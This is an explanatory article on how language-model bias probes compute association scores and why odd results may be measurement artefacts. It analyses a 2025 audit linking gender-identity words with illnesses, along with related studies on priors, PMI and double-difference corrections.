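# Spurious associations in language-model bias probes: telling learned stereotypes from measurement artefacts

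## How bias probes work and what their scores can mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and how people write about one another. A bias probe is a test that measures how strongly a model links identity words with other words, and its result is a number called an association score. Identity words are words or phrases that name a group of people, such as "transgender" or "a woman". The other words may name occupations, character traits or illnesses.

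Association scores are easy to produce but hard to interpret. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) tested 16 models and found, for example, that GPT-2 gave "coronavirus" a lower probability after words for transgender and gender-diverse people than after "a man", and that Mixtral did the same with "parasitic worm infections". No one thinks transgender people are immune to these infections. The models may have learned something false about the group, or the scores may have another cause, such as the rarity of a word. The score alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the reason lies in how researchers obtain it.

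### From a sentence to a number

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word may be split into several. Hafner and colleagues give the example of "nonbinary", which a model may process as "non", "bi" and "nary".

A next-word (autoregressive) model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as RoBERTa, learns to fill a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides. Both kinds return a probability for every token in their vocabulary, and the researcher looks up the tokens relevant to the probe.

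To make these lookups comparable, researchers use a template, a fixed sentence with slots for an identity word and an illness word. In the 2025 audit the template was "The person who is … has …". With "transgender" in one slot and "anxiety" in the other, it reads "The person who is transgender has anxiety". The researcher feeds the model everything up to "has" and reads off the probability of "anxiety" as the next word. Suppose that probability is 0.004 (the figures are invented for illustration). Its natural logarithm, the log-probability, is −5.52. The researcher then runs the same sentence with "a man". If "anxiety" now has a probability of 0.001, the log-probability is −6.91, and the score is the difference:

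log P(anxiety | "The person who is transgender has") − log P(anxiety | "The person who is a man has") = −5.52 − (−6.91) = 1.39

A difference of 1.39 in log probability means that "anxiety" is about four times as probable after "transgender" as after "a man". A score of zero would mean no difference, and a negative score would mean that the illness word is less probable after "transgender".

Many illness names take more than one token. The model then predicts the pieces t₁, t₂ and so on in turn, and their log-probabilities add up:

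log P(phrase | context) = log P(t₁ | context) + log P(t₂ | context, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If "parasitic worm infections" came as three tokens with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.3 and 0.5, the phrase would have a probability of 0.00003 and a log-probability of −10.41. Most of that log-probability comes from the first token, because the other two are fairly predictable after "parasitic".

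The score compares two probabilities, so a change in either one changes it. A negative score for "coronavirus" may mean that the word is unusually improbable after "transgender" or unusually probable after "a man", and the score alone does not show which. (Some researchers therefore also measure a prior, the probability a model gives an illness word when no identity is named.) The score also does not show how large the probabilities are. A fall from one in ten to one in a hundred gives a score of −2.30, and so does a fall from one in a million to one in ten million. Hafner and colleagues count this as an advantage, since ratios bring out changes in very small probabilities, but it also means that a score far from zero can come from a phrase the model would almost never write.

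*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) explains that a next-word model's token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole sentence, whereas a masked model offers no direct way to get one. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a common substitute, which is to hide each token in turn, leaving the rest of the sentence visible, and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. This sum, called a "pseudo-log-likelihood", is useful for ranking sentences, but it is not the sentence's log-probability.

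This matters when a study covers both kinds of model. *WinoQueer* (2023), a benchmark for bias against LGBTQ+ people, pairs a stereotypical sentence about a marginalised group with the same sentence about the majority group, and reports the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability. This percentage can be compared across model types, but the scores of individual sentences cannot. Hafner and colleagues instead put the word of interest at the end of every sentence, so that both kinds of model predict it from the context before it.

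Templates can also hide the identity word instead of the attribute. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) does this and measures the identity word's probability given the rest of the sentence. These raw probabilities differ from the probability of an attribute given an identity, just as the share of nurses who are women differs from the share of women who are nurses.

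### Comparing word vectors

An older family of probes uses word embeddings instead of sentences. A word embedding, or word vector, represents a word as a list of some 300 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. An algorithm computes these numbers from the other words that appear near the word in a body of text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used vectors that the GloVe algorithm computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe counted co-occurrences, meaning two words appearing within a ten-word window.

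The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high cosine means that the two words appear in similar contexts, though not necessarily together. For example, "tumor" and "tumour" rarely appear in the same sentence, but we would expect their vectors to be close.

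On this measure Caliskan and colleagues built the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a in A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b in B} cos(w, b)

The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets:

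d = [mean_{x in X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y in Y} s(y, A, B)] / [standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words w in X and Y]

To compute a p-value, the test subtracts the sum of s over Y from the sum of s over X. It then repeats this calculation for every way of splitting the target words into two sets of equal size. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the original sets, X and Y.

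One of the original tests used six words for mental disease and six for physical disease as targets, with seven words for temporary things and seven for permanent things as attributes. The effect size was 1.38, with mental disease more strongly associated with the temporary words than physical disease was. Tests with pleasant and unpleasant words gave 1.50 for flowers against insects and 1.41 for European American against African American names. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against applying that convention here, because the "subjects" are words and not people. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that tiny differences in cosine can produce a large d if they are consistent from word to word.

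A drawback of the WEAT for studying gender identity is that it needs two distinct sets of targets and two of attributes. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) point out in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* that many categories do not divide neatly in two, and that the size and contents of the word lists can affect the result. Newer models pose another difficulty because a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. According to *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen* (2022), the cosine proved problematic for measuring bias in such models, which led to scores based on template probabilities. Researchers who can see neither vectors nor probabilities have to examine the text a model generates.

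It is uncertain how well any of these scores reflects a model's behaviour in practical use. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the methods, cites several studies that found only a weak or inconsistent relation between bias in word or sentence vectors and bias in practical tasks, and one that found no reliable correlation. It gives a similar caution about template probabilities. Strictly, a template score describes only a model's predictions in one sentence frame, and any broader conclusion needs further support.

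### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers often dismiss an odd score as spurious. In statistics, the standard meaning, repeated in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), is that two variables appear to be related, but only because of coincidence or an outside variable. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 appealed to causality. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it failed to hold in new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80) or was something a human would not have used (53).

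Work on bias probes uses "spurious" loosely for two different things, and the difference determines how useful a score is. The word can mean that the score indicates a link the model does not hold, or that the model holds the link but the link is false of the world. A model holds a link, in this sense, if the group itself shifts the model's predictions across the many ways a text can refer to that group. A shift that comes only from an oddity of the test sentence does not count.

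Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, describe a bias score that is probably an artefact. They had models classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and changed only the word for race, as in "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". On one of their three sets of templates, most of the models they trained for the task misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often for the White group than for others, and the other two sets showed broadly similar trends. The researchers doubt that this reflects bias against White people. Writers of English tend to state a person's race only when that person is not White, so "Black president" is an ordinary phrase and "White president" a strange one. They suggest that the models make more errors on the White sentences because the wording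 is unusual. This is still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge, though they note that studies which establish race in other ways, for instance from metadata, do not show the pattern. Several models produced much the same gaps for text about African Americans, where learned prejudice is a serious candidate explanation. The reason for interpreting the two results differently comes from knowledge of how people write, not from the probe's scores.

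The name test of Caliskan and colleagues found an association that the word vectors contain but that is false of the people who bear the names. The vectors place European American names nearer to pleasant words. This result held up when the names and word lists were both changed, and it matches what psychologists have measured in people, so there is little reason to attribute it to the test itself.

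Hafner and colleagues write that some of the associations in their audit "can be easily ruled out as spurious", and they give coronavirus and worm infections as examples. They write this just after setting aside a full comparison with medical knowledge, so they most likely mean that the associations are medically false, which seems right. But the models did not necessarily learn these associations, because a faulty measurement would also sometimes produce medically false scores. A medically correct score does not show that the measurement is sound either, since a probe that responded only to word rarity would still sometimes match medical knowledge.

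### Four readings of a score

An association score can have four explanations, each calling for a different response. If the model has not learned the association, the score is a measurement artefact. If it has, the association may be a stereotype that the evidence about the group does not support, a medical fact that the evidence does support, or only a pattern in what people write about, with no bearing on who falls ill.

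The low score for "coronavirus" after "transgender" could be an artefact. The identity word might be uncommon in that position, for example, and disturb the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to illness. If so, the probe needs repair and the model should be left alone. Retraining the model would at best waste effort. A developer who tried to close the gap that Kohankhaki and colleagues measured could teach a model to judge text about White people more favourably, only because the probe's phrasing was awkward.

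Suppose instead that the model has learned to associate any illness in transgender people with mental illness, and so fails to predict ordinary infections. That would be a learned stereotype, and the model would need different training text, further training, or to be kept away from patients. Hafner and colleagues fear this kind of error, in which a system attributes a transgender patient's physical complaint to mental illness.

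A model's link between a group and an illness may reflect a medical fact, which is unlikely for coronavirus but plausible for other illnesses. A model that gives "prostate cancer" a lower probability after "a woman" than after "a man" reflects the anatomy of most people whom those words describe. Removing such links would make the model worse at medicine, and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* allows that some associations with a group "may encode important, non-stereotypical knowledge". Even the prostate cancer example is disputed. An influential 2016 method for removing gender bias from word vectors deliberately kept the link between "he" and prostate cancer and between "she" and ovarian cancer. Hafner and colleagues object that this conflates gender with anatomy, since it implies that no one with a prostate could be "she". If they are right, it would be better to tie the illness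 to the organ than to the pronoun. For most illnesses, whether a link reflects a medical fact depends on prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition at a given time, and measuring prevalence requires evidence from outside the model.

The harmless pattern is the easiest to overlook. A news report about a coronavirus patient seldom has reason to mention that the patient is transgender, and an article that does mention that someone is transgender may well be about a court case or a school policy. If the training text follows this pattern, "coronavirus" is a less likely next word after "transgender". The model's estimate would then be accurate, even though no one had asserted anything about infection. A next-word probability estimates how a text continues, and people do not write about illnesses in proportion to how many have them. The sensible response is to leave the model unchanged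 and not treat the score as a statement about health.

Whether such a pattern stays harmless depends on what the model is for. Bell and Wang discuss filters that detect abusive posts. Minority groups receive a lot of abuse online, so the correlation between naming such a group and abuse is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will penalise people who merely describe themselves as gay or lesbian. A gap in news coverage of coronavirus does no damage in a program that drafts headlines, but it could push the right diagnosis down the list in a program that ranks likely diagnoses.

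## The 2025 audit that tested gender identities against 110 illnesses

The illness scores come from a broader study of what concept of gender language models learn, which Hafner and colleagues presented in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. They started from the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that language shapes gender as well as describing it, since people struggle to imagine ways of living they have no words for. From this they concluded that a model should keep gender separate from biological sex, represent every gender word meaningfully, and attach no harmful stereotypes to any of those words. The illness test addresses the last requirement.

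### Models, words and scores

The audit covers five families of openly available models: four versions of GPT-2 from OpenAI, two of RoBERTa from Facebook AI, four of T5 from Google, four of Llama from Meta, and two models from Mistral AI. They range from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All are pre-trained to complete text and have not had the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

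Each model received the template "The person who is … has …" with each of seven identity terms in the first blank: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". "Genderqueer" and "genderfluid" describe people whose gender falls outside the categories of man and woman or changes over time. "Two-spirit" is a term from Indigenous communities in North America.

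Hafner and colleagues filled the other slot with 110 illness words. They drew 70 physical illnesses from the Global Burden of Disease Study 2021, a worldwide estimate of ill health, and 40 mental illnesses from conditions that the American Psychological Association recognises. The physical list ranges from "cold" to "dracunculiasis" (Guinea worm disease). The mental list includes autism and intellectual disability, which many people would not call illnesses, but omits gender dysphoria, the diagnosis for distress at a mismatch between a person's gender and the sex recorded at birth.

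Each score is an illness name's log-probability for a given gender identity minus its log-probability for "a man", giving 660 scores per model and 10,560 in all. For illness names of several tokens, the researchers sum the token log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens. They also do not correct for the prior, although a name's general rarity partly cancels out because the same name appears on both sides of the subtraction.

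The audit used a Mann–Whitney U test to compare mental with physical illnesses. For a given model and identity word, the test ranks all 110 scores and calculates how often chance alone would separate the 40 mental illnesses from the 70 physical ones at least as clearly as observed. Because the test uses only the order of the scores, a disturbance that affects every illness equally doesn't change the result. If "genderqueer" halved the probability of every illness name, each score would fall by 0.69 and the ranking would stay the same.

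A rare identity word could still mislead the test if it affects common and rare illness names differently. Many of the mental illnesses have clinical names of two or three words, such as "intermittent explosive disorder", while the physical list has more everyday words, such as "fever" and "acne". An uneven effect could therefore produce a gap between mental and physical illness that has nothing to do with health.

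The test also treats the 110 names as separate pieces of evidence, although some overlap. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" are the same condition, and "parasites", "parasitic worm infections" and "tapeworm infection" are closely related. The p-values are therefore probably too small. Hafner and colleagues did not correct for running 96 such tests (six identity words in each of 16 models) or test any single illness for significance. They argue that even small differences are meaningful because a model returns the same probabilities every time. That is true of the exact sentence they used, but a slightly different sentence could give a different result.

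### Mental and physical illness by model family

Out of six comparisons per model, these numbers reached p < 0.05:

| Family | Training text ends | Significant comparisons, from smallest to largest model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2017 | 4, 6, 6, 6 | 22 of 24 |
| RoBERTa | about 2019 | 0, 6 | 6 of 12 |
| T5 | about 2019 | 1, 1, 4, 3 | 9 of 24 |
| Llama | 2023 | 4, 5, 4, 2 | 15 of 24 |
| Mistral | about 2023 | 4, 5 | 9 of 12 |

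In total, 61 of the 96 tests were significant, where chance alone would give about five. A significant result shows only that scores differ between the two kinds of illness, but the plots by Hafner and colleagues show that the mental illnesses usually score higher. This pattern needs explaining, even if the p-values are somewhat too small.

The pattern is clearest in GPT-2. In its largest version, GPT-2 XL, "transgender" most strengthens the association with post-traumatic stress, followed by somatic symptom disorder and panic disorder. "A woman" also shifts the model towards mental illness, though less strongly. The larger version of RoBERTa shows the gap for all six identity words, while the smaller version shows it for none. Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, shows it for all five transgender and gender-diverse words but not for "a woman".

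T5 fits the pattern worst. In the largest T5 model, the three illnesses that gain most from "transgender" are lung disease, diabetes and viral skin infections, and the one that loses most is obsessive-compulsive disorder. The largest Llama model also fits it poorly. For "two-spirit", its highest scores go to acne, autism and infections, and two of its three lowest scores go to mental illnesses (binge eating disorder and dissociative amnesia).

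Hafner and colleagues write both that the models "consistently" pathologise these identities, or treat them as a sign of illness, and that "most" models do. The counts support "most". The counts are mixed on whether larger models do this more. In four of the five families the largest model has more significant comparisons than the smallest, but in Llama the number falls from four to two. The trend was clearer in a separate test of how firmly the models tie gender to sex characteristics, where the score rose from 0.42 in the smallest T5 model to 3.22 in Mixtral. The claim that larger models are more biased is therefore right about gender and sex but less certain for illness.

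Among the largest models of the five families, body dysmorphia appears eight times in the lists of the three highest-scoring illnesses, including once for "a woman". Hafner and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to associate it with transgender and gender-diverse people. They may be right, but the similarity between two names could also explain the result. Body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, sounds very like gender dysphoria, which is missing from the word list. A model that gives "dysphoria" a high probability after "transgender" might give some of that probability to the most similar name on the list. Adding "gender dysphoria" to the list would be an easy first check.

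### Coronavirus and worm infections

Some models rated coronavirus and parasitic worm infections as *less* likely for transgender and gender-diverse people than for men. This result is easy to misread because associating a group with a disease usually means suggesting that its members have it, whereas an association in the audit can be positive or negative. The researchers' main finding, about mental illness, is a positive association, so a reader may assume the same of the infections. Hafner and colleagues do little to prevent this in their summary, where they write that some models "associate" these illnesses "as unlikely" for the groups concerned. Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, says more plainly that GPT-2 is more likely to complete the sentence with "coronavirus" after "a man" than after "genderqueer".

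The direction of the association matters because the possible harms differ. A model that linked transgender people to infection would repeat an old slur about disease carriers. The researchers fear that a model with the opposite association might overlook an infection in a transgender patient.

The lists of the three highest and three lowest illnesses for each model and identity word give more detail than the written results. The "GPT-2" in the coronavirus example is GPT-2 XL. In that model, coronavirus has the lowest score of all 110 illnesses for each of the five transgender and gender-diverse words, but also for "a woman", which Hafner and colleagues do not mention in their text. If every identity word scores low against "a man", then "a man" is the most likely source of the odd result.

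GPT-2's training text ends in 2017, two years before COVID-19. Coronaviruses were then in the news mainly because of SARS and MERS, and reports of single cases, in which "a man" had caught the virus, may have made the word unusually probable after that phrase. Measuring the probability of "coronavirus" after "a person" would test this guess. Coronavirus is among the three lowest illnesses in only nine of the 96 lists. Six of those come from GPT-2 XL, two from the larger RoBERTa, one from another GPT-2 model, and none from a T5, Llama or Mistral model.

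The worm infections are a better case for a link with transgender identity. In Mixtral they have the lowest score for "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer" and "genderfluid", though they are not among the lowest three for "two-spirit". In all six Llama and Mistral models, they are among the lowest three for at least one transgender or gender-diverse word but never for "a woman", which an oddity of "a man" alone would not explain.

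Other models give the opposite result. The second-smallest T5 places worm infections among the three most associated illnesses for "nonbinary" and "two-spirit", and the largest T5 gives them the highest score of all for "a woman".

Even in Llama and Mistral, the words differ in a second way. "A man" and "a woman" are common phrases with an article, while the other five are single, rarer adjectives. A fall in the probability of "parasitic worm infections" could come from the adjectives' meaning or from their rarity and grammar. The other names at the bottom of the lists give some reason to suspect rarity and grammar. Dracunculiasis, a physical illness, and trichotillomania (compulsive hair-pulling), a mental one, both appear there repeatedly, and few people ever write either name.

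### The 47 random nouns

The audit includes a baseline of unrelated words only in its test of sex characteristics. In that test, the sentence names one of ten characteristics, as in "The person who has testosterone is …", and the model predicts the gender word. Hafner and colleagues used a software library to generate 50 random nouns of 9 to 13 letters. They removed "bartender", "instructor" and "creationist" because these describe people, which left 47 nouns, including "windscreen", "courthouse" and "pepperoni". They then checked whether each gender word was more probable than the median random noun.

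Gender-identity words often fell below the random nouns. In the largest T5 model, all five transgender and gender-diverse words consistently did, as did "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" in Mixtral. The researchers take this as a sign that such models may not have learned that the words refer to people.

If Mixtral does not know what "genderqueer" means, it can hardly have learned that genderqueer people are mentally ill, yet it shows a significant gap between mental and physical illness for this word. However, the noun test's low probability for the word in one position does not show that the model fails to understand it. English speakers who know the word "bilharzia" also seldom expect it next. If Mixtral does understand "genderqueer", the illness scores could still reflect a learned link. If it represents the word poorly, the illness scores after it may be little more than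 noise.

The illness test does not use the nouns, and it could not have used them unchanged, because its prompt contains the gender word and the model predicts the illness. An equivalent baseline, or negative control, would put an unrelated description such as "left-handed" in the identity slot, or an unrelated noun in the illness slot. The audit has neither, so it cannot show how large a score an uncommon adjective produces when gender is not involved.

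### Pathologisation and diagnostic overshadowing

The researchers expected a link to mental illness before they measured it. They argue that societies enforce narrow gender norms partly by treating people who break them as ill. Psychiatry took part directly. The standard American manual of mental disorders listed "gender identity disorder" until 2013, when "gender dysphoria" replaced it, and critics argue that the new term still leaves doctors as gatekeepers. A model that learns from text written under such classifications could be expected to absorb them, which makes a learned link to mental illness more plausible than one between two words chosen at random. The theory gives no particular reason to expect links to infections such as worms.

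Hafner and colleagues worry most about diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician attributes a physical complaint to mental illness and does not investigate it. Hallyburton (2022), in *Diagnostic overshadowing*, traces the term to the early 1980s, when it described clinicians who attributed psychological problems to a patient's intellectual disability. Writers began using it in the current sense about 25 years later. People with mental illnesses die on average ten years earlier than others, mostly from heart disease and cancer, and Hallyburton names overshadowing as one possible reason.

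In the usual definition, the patient already has a psychiatric diagnosis. The audit extends the idea to patients who may have none, with the identity word in place of the diagnosis. Suppose a transgender man consults a program about a cough and fever. If the word "transgender" raises the program's estimate for panic disorder and lowers its estimate for lung disease, the program might suggest anxiety first.

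In posts analysed in *Systemic transphobia and ongoing barriers to healthcare for transgender and nonbinary people*, transgender patients describe a similar error by clinicians, who blamed hormone treatment for symptoms that had begun before it. Clinicians can also make the opposite error. *Gender-affirming care through the lens of abnormal illness behaviour* uses the term "diagnostic overshadowing" for cases where clinicians focus on a patient's gender and miss depression or anxiety. A developer who removed every link between transgender identity and mental illness might therefore replace the first error with the second.

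### From a score to a stereotype

To conclude from these scores that a model has learned a stereotype, and that the stereotype could harm patients, one has to accept five premises:

1. The model gives the illness word a different probability after the identity word than after "a man".
2. The difference is due to the group that the word names, and not to the word's rarity, its grammar or something odd about "a man".
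3. The difference persists when the sentence refers to the group in another way.
4. The evidence about the group does not support the link.
5. The link affects what the model does with a patient's case.

The audit measures the difference in probability directly, and there is no reason to doubt that measurement. The evidence that the group causes the difference is only indirect. Five differently spelled words produce a similar shift towards mental illness in most of the models, so the quirks of a single word cannot fully explain it. But all five differ from "a man" in the same ways, and the study does not control for those shared differences.

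Hafner and colleagues do not discuss word frequency as a rival explanation for the illness scores. They argue that the more often language expresses a gender norm, the more normal it seems, which makes the scarcity of words like "genderqueer" part of the harm. That is a reasonable argument about erasure, but an illness score that resulted from scarcity would be a measurement artefact.

Every illness score comes from one template, so the audit did not test whether the link persists in other sentences. "A transgender patient was diagnosed with …" might give different results. The researchers acknowledge a different limit on their findings, which is that they worked only in English.

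The researchers dismiss the links to the two infections as spurious, but otherwise treat comparison with medical knowledge as "beyond the scope" of the study. They give no prevalence figures for their main finding, the link to mental illness, so the audit cannot distinguish a false belief about transgender people from an accurate one or an exaggeration of a real difference.

The audit also does not test how any model handles a patient. Its researchers say that the risks in practical use are "still poorly understood" and advise against using language models in healthcare settings where biased decisions could widen existing disparities. Other teams have since tested different models on patient cases. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases, varying only the description of the patient.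 The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for a Black transgender woman as for the same patient with no description. They were 1.63 times as high for a Black homeless patient, so the effect is not limited to gender. Overshadowing in the full sense would also require the models to neglect the bowel complaint, and this study's researchers highlight no such neglect.

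Clinical detail may weaken the effect. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, asked seven models to give a single appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender (not transgender) candidate. Given only names, ages and gender details, four of the models clearly favoured the transgender candidate for mental health appointments. When the researchers added equally urgent symptoms for both candidates, the biases across the specialties they tested shrank but did not disappear. The audit's template contains no symptoms, so its scores may overstate how much an identity word would sway a model that is also given the patient's symptoms.

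## Common and rare illness names

The 110 illness names in the 2025 audit range from the very common "cold" to the very rare "dracunculiasis". A language model gives "cold" a far higher probability, whoever the sentence is about. This difference in priors has nothing to do with any group, but it can affect an association score, depending on what the probe compares.

### Correcting for the prior

The usual correction comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They wanted to know how strongly BERT, a masked model from Google, linked "he" and "she" with words such as "programmer". BERT might prefer "he" in "___ is a programmer" merely because it expects "he" at the start of almost any sentence. They therefore hid the occupation as well and measured how probable "he" was in "___ is a ___". Their score compares the two:

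log P("he" | "___ is a programmer") − log P("he" | "___ is a ___")

A positive score means that the occupation makes "he" more probable. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) explains that a negative score means the occupation makes "he" less probable. Subtracting the score for "she" from the score for "he" gives the measure of bias.

Kurita and colleagues corrected for the identity word, because that was the word BERT had to predict. In the audit's template the model predicts the illness, so the correction has to be turned around:

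corrected score = log P(illness | identity) − log P(illness | neutral context)

The neutral context could be "The person has". If "coronavirus" has a log-probability of −10.5 after "transgender" and −10.3 in the neutral context (both numbers are invented), the corrected score is −0.2, so the identity word has hardly changed the prediction.

This score has the same form as pointwise mutual information, or PMI, an older measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) builds a bias measure on it. For an illness i and an identity g,

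PMI(i, g) = log [P(i, g) / (P(i) P(g))] = log P(i | g) − log P(i)

The second step holds because P(i, g) equals P(i | g) times P(g). The corrected score is therefore a PMI if the neutral context gives the true overall probability P(i). That probability is the average of P(i | g) over all the people the sentence could describe, weighted by how often writers mention them. "The person has" only approximates that average, and a different neutral sentence would give a somewhat different prior.

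PMI is also symmetrical, so in theory correcting the identity word, as Kurita and colleagues did, gives the same result as correcting the illness word. But a masked model predicts the two words separately, so the results may differ.

The correction made BERT's associations easier to detect. On the word lists of five earlier WEAT tests, Kurita and colleagues found a significant association every time, whereas the cosine test applied to BERT found none. But another of their results suggests that a general preference for "he" survived the correction. BERT still associated 80.0% of a list of positive adjectives more strongly with "he" than with "she", and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. A stereotype about men would normally favour one kind of adjective over the other. "He" seems instead to gain whenever a real word replaces the second blank, in which case the neutral sentence for this test,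 "___ is ___", did not fully correct for the preference.

### Two groups or two illnesses

The choice of neutral context stops mattering when a probe compares two groups on the same illness. Write m for "a man" and 0 for the neutral context:

[log P(i | g) − log P(i | 0)] − [log P(i | m) − log P(i | 0)] = log P(i | g) − log P(i | m)

The prior appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves the audit's own score. Hafner and colleagues therefore did not distort their comparison by omitting the prior. For example, "dracunculiasis" is improbable after both "a man" and "genderqueer", so its rarity alone cannot produce a gap between them.

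The prior is still worth measuring because it shows which group a gap comes from. Suppose "coronavirus" has a log-probability of −9.0 after "a man", −10.5 after "transgender" and −10.3 in the neutral sentence. The audit's score is then −1.5. Subtracting the neutral value gives corrected scores of +1.3 for "a man" and −0.2 for "transgender", so nearly all of the gap comes from "a man".

Comparing two illnesses, i and j, within one group is another matter:

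log P(i | g) − log P(j | g) = [corrected score of i − corrected score of j] + [log P(i | 0) − log P(j | 0)]

Here the priors do not cancel, because one illness name can be more probable than the other even in the neutral sentence. That difference can easily be larger than any effect of the group. If a probe shows that "depression" is more probable than "celiac disease" after "transgender", the reason may be only that people write about depression more often.

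### The double difference

A comparison between groups on one illness has a weakness too. An identity word can lower the probability of every illness name at once. After "The person who is transgender has", a model may expect "the right to" or "been", which leaves less probability for illnesses of any kind. The remedy is to compare the groups on a second illness and subtract:

double difference = [log P(i | g) − log P(i | m)] − [log P(j | g) − log P(j | m)]

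With invented log-probabilities for coronavirus and diabetes:

| | "a man" | "transgender" | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | −9.0 | −10.5 | −1.5 |
| Diabetes | −7.0 | −8.4 | −1.4 |
| Coronavirus minus diabetes | −2.0 | −2.1 | **−0.1** |

Almost all of the apparent strong negative link between "transgender" and "coronavirus" is not specific to coronavirus. "Coronavirus" is only 22% as probable after "transgender" as after "a man", a raw gap of −1.5, but "diabetes" falls to 25%, which leaves a double difference of −0.1.

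"Coronavirus" gets 11.9% of the model's combined probability for the two names after "a man" and 10.9% after "transgender". The double difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding odds. Epidemiologists use the same kind of odds ratio to compare illness in two groups. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* also approximates its PMI measure by an odds ratio, so its significance tests need little computation.

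The audit's comparison of mental with physical illnesses already follows this logic, since a shift common to all 110 names does not affect it. Its statement about coronavirus, however, rests on a single gap. The invented numbers do not describe GPT-2 XL, where coronavirus had the lowest score for all six identity words. The double difference between coronavirus and any other illness on the list would therefore also be negative, so a fall common to all illness names cannot be the whole explanation. Using "a woman" instead of "a man" as the reference group might still remove much of the gap.

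The illness used for comparison may itself be linked to the identity term. In the largest T5 model, diabetes was among the three illnesses that gained most from "transgender", so nearly every other illness in that model would appear to have a negative link when compared with it. The median gap over many illnesses is a safer baseline than any single illness.

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, applied a double difference to other stereotypes, using an opposite where the example above uses diabetes. In Llama-3.1-8B, "good at math" had an average log-probability per token of −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls", a gap of −0.33 that seems to link girls with being good at mathematics. But the values for "bad at math" were −3.26 and −2.78, a gap of −0.48, which links girls with being bad at it as well. Subtracting the second gap from the first reverses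 the direction, giving +0.15, a slight lean towards boys being good at mathematics.

Across nine model configurations and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes produced the same contradiction. Stepanova and colleagues also tested their measure on facts with a known answer, such as whether ovens are hot or cold, and it separated them well. The measure was less stable under rewording. When they split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves, the two halves' rankings of the stereotypes correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7. Since no illness has an opposite, a medical probe has to use another illness for comparison, and that illness may have a link of its own.

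### A test that compares two illnesses

*Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models* (Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi, 2024) uses the riskier comparison. The study gave 15 models pairs of sentences such as "The gay patient needs treatment for HIV" and "The gay patient needs treatment for pneumonia". One sentence in each pair names an illness or stigma that the medical literature records as a stereotype about the group, and the other names an illness that the literature does not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, and the study treats 50% as unbiased.

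Every model scored above 50% on both tests. The mean score was 74.34% for race (range 63.12% to 83.65%) and 77.73% for LGBTQ+ identities (range 68.32% to 88.74%).

A model might ignore the patient's identity and prefer whichever illness name is more common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its log-probabilities are −6.0 for HIV, −6.5 for depression and −7.5 for obesity, three of the stereotypical items, and −7.0 for asthma, −8.0 for migraine and −11.0 for celiac disease, three of the others. Pairing each stereotypical illness with each of the others gives nine pairs. The model prefers the stereotypical illness in eight of them, all except obesity and asthma, so it scores 89% for gay and straight patients alike.

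The 50% mark is therefore the right baseline only if the two lists are about equally probable to begin with. Xie and colleagues do not describe matching the names by frequency or length, or correcting for either. Without counts, it is hard to say which way their real lists lean. The LGBTQ+ list has short, common names such as "HIV", "AIDS" and "depression", but the comparison list has "diabetes" and "asthma" as well as "celiac disease". On the race lists, "stroke" and "obesity" count as stereotypical, but so does "sarcoidosis", which is surely rarer than "pneumonia".

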